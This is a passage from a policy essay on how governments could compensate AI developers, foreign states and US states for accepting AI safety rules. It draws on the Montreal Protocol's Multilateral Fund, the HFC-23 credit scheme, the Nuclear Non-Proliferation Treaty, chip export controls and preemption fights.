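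Liability protection is also hard to withdraw. In 1957 Congress limited the liability of nuclear power companies to help the new industry get insurance. The scheme was meant to last ten years, but Congress has repeatedly extended it, and the current version runs until 2065. Nuclear companies do have to contribute to a fund for victims, and AI developers could do the same in return for a limit on their liability.

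### Contracts and computing power

Governments buy AI, so they can favour developers that accept stricter testing. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A government can attach safety conditions to such a contract and decline to renew it if the developer breaks them. But a developer with billions in revenue may not change much for $200 million. Companies that have already won government work also find it easier to win more, and an agency that depends on one company's model may hesitate to punish it.

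Land, electricity and computing power may be worth more to developers than another contract. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites to companies that would build AI data centres and meet conditions on security and clean power. President Trump revoked the order six months later. A developer that had accepted extra safety duties in return for a site would therefore have wanted a signed lease before complying.

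### Rules that also bind rivals

A developer may accept a rule more readily if its competitors have to follow it too. Suppose safety testing costs a developer 10, and releasing a model later than an untested rival costs it another 30 in lost sales. The developer loses 40 if it tests alone, but only 10 if everyone has to test. Extending the rule to competitors costs taxpayers nothing, and the public gets safer models from every developer. This works less well if foreign rivals can avoid the rule, particularly those that publish their models for anyone to download.

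But an established company may support a rule because newcomers cannot afford to follow it. A draft executive order from late 2025, quoted in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, blamed state AI laws on supporters of a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture here means companies shaping a law to serve themselves.

The accusation does not fit the FRONTIER Act very well, because the bill spares small companies. A developer counts as "large" if, over three years, it has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. If continuing assessments cost $20 million a year, that would be about 1.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that has just reached the higher threshold, but more than the entire annual revenue of one that has just reached the lower.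 Applying the assessments to everyone would therefore have created a serious barrier to entry. The co-sponsor Scott Franklin says in a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), that the bill targets only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models.

If anything, the thresholds are too generous to some newcomers. A company has to exceed both figures, so one that spent $20 billion on training but had not yet sold much would escape the duties of a large developer. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. If dangerous models became cheap to train, the department could not extend the rules to smaller developers unless Congress changed the law.

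### What developers' political spending suggests

Companies have many reasons to exaggerate what a rule would cost them, so their spending may be a better guide to what they value. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it wants one national framework instead of separate state rules. If the donors cared only about preempting state rules and thought $100 million would make preemption 10 percentage points more likely, preemption would have to be worth at least $1 billion to them to justify the spending.

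That figure is only illustrative, because the donors have other aims and some are investors rather than developers. The donors also disagree with other parts of the industry. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards. A concession that satisfies one developer may therefore do little for another.

In Europe, companies have sought delay and narrower rules. Soares cites an analysis by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, in which business groups accounted for 69 per cent of European Commission meetings in 2025 and non-governmental organisations for 16 per cent. A Corporate Europe Observatory researcher described one consultation on AI in which only one of the 11 or 12 participants came from civil society. Meeting counts measure access rather than influence, but industry did get much of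 what it wanted. Besides the postponement, the EU moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and into separate product law, after intense pressure from industry and the German government, according to EDRi.

### Which concessions would last

A concession that helps companies through a transition should end when the transition ends. Several of the concessions on offer would continue past that point, and some would put newcomers at a disadvantage.

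| Concession | When it ends | Effect on newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| More time for everyone to comply | On a fixed date | Little or none |
| Exemption for existing systems | When the design changes, or never | They pay costs that older rivals avoid |
| Preemption of state laws | Only if the law includes an end date | Helps those that state laws would have covered |
| Protection from lawsuits | Rarely, since companies come to rely on it | Helps those that can afford to qualify |
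| Contracts and computing power | When the contract or lease ends | Favours companies with a track record |
| Rules that also bind rivals | Never, but the public keeps benefiting | Little, if small companies are exempt |

Extra time to comply is the safest of these concessions, provided the government keeps to the deadline. Rules that bind rivals are the only lasting concession that directly serves the regulation's purpose. An open-ended exemption for existing systems is the worst, because it gives established companies an advantage over newcomers and a reason to keep selling old designs.

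### Do such rich companies need compensation?

The best argument against compensating AI developers is that they can easily afford the rules. The strictest duties in the FRONTIER Act would apply only to companies that had spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. Assessments costing $20 million a year would add about 0.6 per cent to that spending. These companies also had plenty of warning of regulation when they invested. Some have asked for rules, and there is little sense in paying a company to accept what it has requested. Anthropic, for example, wants Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models.

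The best argument for offering concessions, even to companies that don't need them, is that a rich company can afford to fight a law for years, leaving the public at risk in the meantime. Suppose a law would prevent $1 billion of harm a year, and a concession that costs the public $100 million a year would get it passed two years sooner. The earlier start would save the public $2 billion. A concession lasting five years would cost $500 million and clearly be worth making, but one lasting 30 years would cost $3 billion, so the public would do better to wait.

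On balance, governments should not pay the leading developers or exempt their products indefinitely. They can offer a single set of rules, enough time to comply, protection for trade secrets and a quick hearing in court, all of which would make a law fairer even if no developer had asked for them. Preemption, which would override state laws, is the most valuable thing Congress can offer, so Congress should not grant it before the federal rules work. Congress could keep state laws in force until the Commerce Department's requirements take effect, and let the state laws return if the department stops updating those requirements.

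## Payments and concessions between governments

Companies can lobby against an AI law but have to obey it once it takes effect, whereas governments can refuse to sign a treaty, or sign it and later leave or cheat. Payments between governments are also harder to enforce. A power company in Alberta could sue the province over a missed instalment, but no court can force one country's treasury to pay another.

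### What makes a state join and stay

A state gains by joining an agreement if

P + B > C,

where P is the payment it receives, C is what it gives up by accepting the limit, and B is its share of the benefit that its own participation creates. B is often small, because a country that stays outside still enjoys most of the safety that the members produce.

Suppose a limit on training AI models costs a country 10 a year for ten years, and the added safety from its participation is worth 3 a year to it. Ignoring interest, it will join for any total payment above 70. If it gets 80 at the start, it gains 10 by joining and staying for all ten years. But once it has the money, staying costs 10 a year and brings only 3, so it does better to leave. If it instead gets 8 a year for as long as it complies, it is better off by 1 each year it stays, but it has to trust the other countries to keep paying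 for ten years.

The government could also take the payment of 8 and secretly ignore the limit. It gains 1 a year if it complies and 8 if it cheats undetected. If getting caught costs it only that year's payment, it gains more on average by cheating if the chance of detection is below 87.5 per cent. If getting caught also brings trade sanctions that cost it 20, a chance above 25 per cent is enough to deter it.

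### The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to cut their use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries used most of these chemicals, but China and India were likely to use far more as their people bought refrigerators. Neither would join without money and technology. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

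The treaty's *Article 5* (Ozone Secretariat) also gives developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person. Under *Article 10* (Ozone Secretariat), rich countries pay into the Fund, which covers "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. Under the Multilateral Fund's (2025) rules for HFCs, a later group of chemicals that warm the climate, a maker of household refrigerators can generally get up to $13.76 for each kilogram it phases out, so a factory that uses 100 tonnes a year could get about $1.4 million. A chemical plant that closes can claim for lost profit and for compensating its displaced workers.

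The treaty gives recipients some protection if the money runs short, because it makes their compliance depend on the funding. A country that cannot comply because of a shortfall can notify the other members, who must then meet to discuss the problem before they can start proceedings against that country. If the members cannot reach consensus on a decision about the Fund, the decision requires a majority of the donors and a majority of the recipients.

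The Protocol also banned members from trading in the controlled chemicals with most outsiders, which made staying out less attractive and cost the donors very little. The effect of the ban is hard to separate from that of the money, but China and India held out until the Fund was on offer, so the money probably mattered.

The Multilateral Fund reports that its budget was $160 million for its first three years. The budget then stayed between $450 million and $573 million per three-year period until 2023, and rose to $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that the Fund had paid out $3.9 billion by 2025, and that developing countries had phased out about 510,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage they do. Over 90 per cent of the money approved for individual countries went to the larger users. Countries worldwide have phased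 out 99.5 per cent of these chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

This is an impressive return, but substitutes for CFCs turned out fairly cheap. A country that gives up training advanced AI might lose far more, and nobody can yet offer it a safe substitute that does the same job.

The Fund will also pay some factories to convert a second time, even if it paid for the first conversion. Many factories replaced CFCs with HFCs, and in 2016 the members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs as well. Paying these factories again is fair, since HFCs were an approved alternative when they switched. But an AI agreement would probably need revising much more often, and each revision would give states another chance to ask for money.

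In November 2026 the members met in Kigali again to set the budget for 2027 to 2029. The Protocol's expert panel had put the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The members agreed on $695 million, made up of $360 million in new contributions and $335 million left over from earlier years. The new contributions are less than 30 per cent of the panel's lowest estimate. The Ozone Secretariat calls the total adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought it too low. If the leftover money runs out before the work is finished, some recipients may use their right to fall behind.

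### Factories that made more gas in order to destroy it

Chemical companies also received payments for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and some of them responded by producing more of it. This incentive came from the Clean Development Mechanism of the Kyoto Protocol, a separate climate treaty, not from the Multilateral Fund. From 2006 the mechanism let projects in developing countries earn carbon credits, which they could sell to governments and companies in rich countries.

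HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant. Each tonne destroyed earned 11,700 credits, because the scheme counted the gas as 11,700 times as harmful as carbon dioxide. At €12 a credit, destroying a tonne was worth about €140,000. A factory making 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year could sell about €20 million of credits if it ran efficiently, with 1.4 per cent by-product, and about €42 million if it let the by-product rise to 3 per cent.

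Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unchecked* (2024), one plant stopped making the refrigerant when it could earn no more credits and started again when it could. A 2007 estimate valued the credits by 2012 at €4.7 billion, while destroying the HFC-23 would cost about €100 million. India's largest producer used its profits to build a chemicals complex that included a new plant for the same type of refrigerant. China's government took 65 per cent of its companies' credit revenue and had earned about $2 billion by the end of 2012, mostly from HFC-23.

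The scheme may still have done little harm to the climate. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) examined 12 projects in China and Mexico. Some credits represented no real reduction, but the rules also set cautious limits, so the plants destroyed a lot of gas without earning credits for it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This answers the charge that the credits greatly increased emissions, but leaves the complaint that buyers paid around 47 times what the destruction cost.

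The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013, and many companies threatened to release the gas again. The Multilateral Fund later helped to pay for controls at much lower prices. In 2021 it approved $3.8 million for a Mexican plant that had earned an estimated $136 million from credits between 2006 and 2011. The Fund covers the cost of the work rather than paying for the harm avoided, as the credits did. Its HFC programme also has cut-off dates, 2020 for most countries and 2024 for the rest, so that nobody can build new capacity just to get paid for converting it.

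Verification is still weak. Atmospheric measurements imply that the world emitted about 13,900 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2022, but known sources explain at most about 3,500. From 2015 to 2022, unreported emissions from China accounted for an estimated 20 to 50 per cent of the gap. At the 2026 meeting, members asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily. AI training releases no distinctive gas that a foreign government could measure, though large data centres are hard to hide.

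### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, offered technology more than money to states without nuclear weapons. These states promised not to acquire such weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons, a form of grandfathering, but promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

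IAEA members got reactors mostly by buying them, and free help has been modest. The 2024 target for the agency's Technical Cooperation Fund was €96 million, less than a third of the Multilateral Fund's yearly budget at the time. The IAEA reports that 111 of its 177 members paid their full share that year and 50 paid nothing.

Disarmament is the part of the bargain that critics most often accuse the nuclear powers of breaking. The world has far fewer warheads than in the 1980s, but all five states still have nuclear weapons and China is building more. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without agreement on its substantive work, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). It was the third such failure in a row. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) lists the Middle East and Iran's nuclear programme among the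 disputes.

The treaty has still done well at its main task. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts in the 1960s thought possible. There are nine today. Many members would probably have gone without such weapons anyway, because of the expense or because an ally had promised to defend them, so the offer of technology explains only part of this success. The main nuclear suppliers also weakened the offer in 2008 by agreeing to trade with India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty.

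Experts disagree about whether sharing civilian nuclear technology helped spread nuclear weapons. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found that states were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they had received IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium. The direction of causation is uncertain, because a government that already wants a weapon has reason to ask for that kind of help.

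*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) lists 28 countries that built or inherited power reactors and did not pursue weapons between 1945 and 2009. Only five other countries began a power programme first and a weapons programme later, and of these only Argentina had a working power reactor before its weapons programme started. A power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but it also attracts inspectors and spies and leaves a country dependent on imported fuel. Only about a dozen countries make fuel for the most common type of reactor. Israel and North Korea instead built secret facilities without a power programme.

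Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing that civilian aid can hold back a weapons programme. He studied Yugoslavia, where international contacts made it easier for scientists to leave. One country is weak evidence for a general rule, but the findings of Miller and of Brown and Kaplow are reasonably consistent with each other. Supplying reactors and fuel seems much safer than supplying the means to make the fuel.

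North Korea's 1994 deal with the United States shows how an exchange of payments for concessions can fail on both sides. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year.

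### Sharing AI with states that accept limits

Proposals for AI follow both models. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) suggests that the United States and its allies regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and keep chips away from states that would undercut the rules. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis and colleagues, 2025) considers sharing computing power and other resources, access to AI systems, or the money those systems earn.

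The US government came close to such a bargain in January 2025. A rule issued in President Biden's last days would have capped most countries at roughly 50,000 advanced AI chips through 2027. A government could have doubled its cap by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply, and made separate deals instead. In November 2025 it allowed two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top chips if they met security and reporting requirements. These conditions were meant to keep the technology secure, particularly from China, and did not limit how powerful a model either country could train.

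In February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund, without such conditions, to help developing countries build skills and get affordable computing power. Countries that miss out on AI, or lose call-centre jobs to it, are harmed by the technology rather than by its regulation. The fund would help with that harm, but it would give countries no reason to accept limits on AI unless donors made the money conditional on accepting them.

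How far sharing spreads the dangerous capability depends mostly on what a country receives.

| Offer | How the recipient could get around a limit | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered to the country | Train its own models, or resell the chips | No |
| Computing power rented from abroad | Train models, though the supplier can monitor use | Yes |
| Access to a finished model | Misuse it, or train a weaker copy on its answers | Yes, but not the copy |
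| The model itself | Remove its safeguards and retrain it | No |
| Money | Buy chips from someone else | Only future payments |

Access to a finished model is the closest equivalent to imported reactor fuel. The recipient gets much of the benefit without learning to make the product, and the supplier can end access if the recipient breaks the agreement. But a state may not want to depend on a supplier that could cut it off for other reasons. Suppose training its own model would cost a country $5 billion a year, and losing access to a foreign one would cost it $20 billion. If it sees a 30 per cent chance each year of losing access, relying on the foreign model has an expected cost of $6 billion a year, so it will train its own. At 10 per cent, the expected cost is $2 billion, and it can accept the offer of access.

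Other countries have reason to take the risk of being cut off seriously after the US order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models in June 2026. The IAEA partly addresses the same problem in nuclear power by keeping a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for members whose supply fails for political reasons. An AI agreement could similarly keep spare computing power and a copy of a model in a neutral country. That would make an offer of access to AI more believable, but it would also give thieves another copy to steal and reduce the supplier's leverage.

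Of the possible concessions, money spreads the capability least, at least directly. A government could receive a share of AI companies' revenue as long as inspectors confirmed it was complying. Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes letting foreign governments and citizens buy shares in the leading developers. Shareholders would have less reason to start a rival project, but they would profit from faster development, so they might resist limits on the companies they own.

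Rented computing power and model access, provided year by year, look better for a first agreement than shipments of chips. They would suit small and middle-sized states best. China can train advanced models itself, so access to American ones would be worth much less to it, and it would probably want the United States to accept the same limits.

### Chip controls

The United States has so far dealt with China through restrictions, barring sales of the most advanced AI chips since October 2022 and offering nothing in return. The controls require neither China's consent nor a budget, but they also obtain no promise from China. Chinese companies remain free to train whatever they can with the chips they have, and the United States has no right to inspect what they do.

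Uncompensated losers look for ways around a rule. Some Chinese companies bought smuggled chips, and others rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which the controls did not clearly forbid. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets these rentals by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

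The new rule may also hurt countries it does not target. A data centre in Malaysia that built its business on Chinese customers could lose them, and the United States has offered it no compensation either. The Malaysian government will have less reason to help enforce the rule than if it had received something in exchange.

China has retaliated too. In 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in chips, and in 2025 it restricted exports of several rare earths. It has also put more money into its own chip industry. Some of this would have happened without the controls, but the controls gave Chinese buyers a strong reason to support domestic suppliers.

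The United States could have traded some relief from its chip export controls for limits on AI. Instead, in December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25 per cent of the revenue. He obtained no commitment on safety. A trade for safety commitments would have been hard to negotiate, compliance would have been even harder to check, and more chips would have made China's models stronger. But a government that intends to make a concession anyway gives up little by asking for something in return, and it can no longer bargain with the concession after making it.

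### What US states lose from preemption

Congress can preempt a US state's AI rules without the state's consent. The FRONTIER Act would remove much of the authority over catastrophic risks that California and New York relied on to pass AI safety laws in 2025.

The first large offer of money came in 2025. In May the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate could not easily include this pause on its own in a budget bill, so Senator Ted Cruz tied it to federal broadband grants. In a later version, states that accepted the pause could share $500 million in new money, an average of $10 million per state, or $1 million for each year of the pause. Critics feared that the wording put at risk the $42 billion Congress had already set aside for broadband.

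State officials of both parties objected. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress against the ban, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked the Senate to remove it. The Senate did so on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The money was tiny, but a larger sum might not have helped much, because the officials mainly argued that they needed to protect their residents.

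The next attempt relied on a threat. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and, as far as federal law allowed, to deny those states the broadband money left over after they had paid for their networks. Officials had put the leftover sum at about $21 billion nationwide. He also told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants. A state that expected this money would be worse off either way, because it would lose the money or give up its laws without compensation.

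The threat may also be legally weak. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 per cent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012 it ruled that Congress could not make a state expand Medicaid by threatening to withhold all of its existing Medicaid money, which could be more than 10 per cent of the state's budget. The broadband money is much smaller, but Congress never made it depend on states' AI laws, and an agency has less freedom than Congress to add conditions.

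Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, responded that an executive order cannot override state legislation, and he kept pushing for a state AI law. New York's governor signed the state's AI safety law just over a week after the order. Colorado paused enforcement of its AI law in April 2026, but probably more because of xAI's lawsuit than because of the grants.

Congress could offer states a role in enforcement, which is closer to what they would lose. Federal laws on children's online privacy and on medical records let state attorneys general sue companies that break them. An AI law could do the same, and could give states access to the incident reports that developers send to the federal government. Developers would still have a single set of rules, and governors could tell voters that their state had kept the power to enforce.
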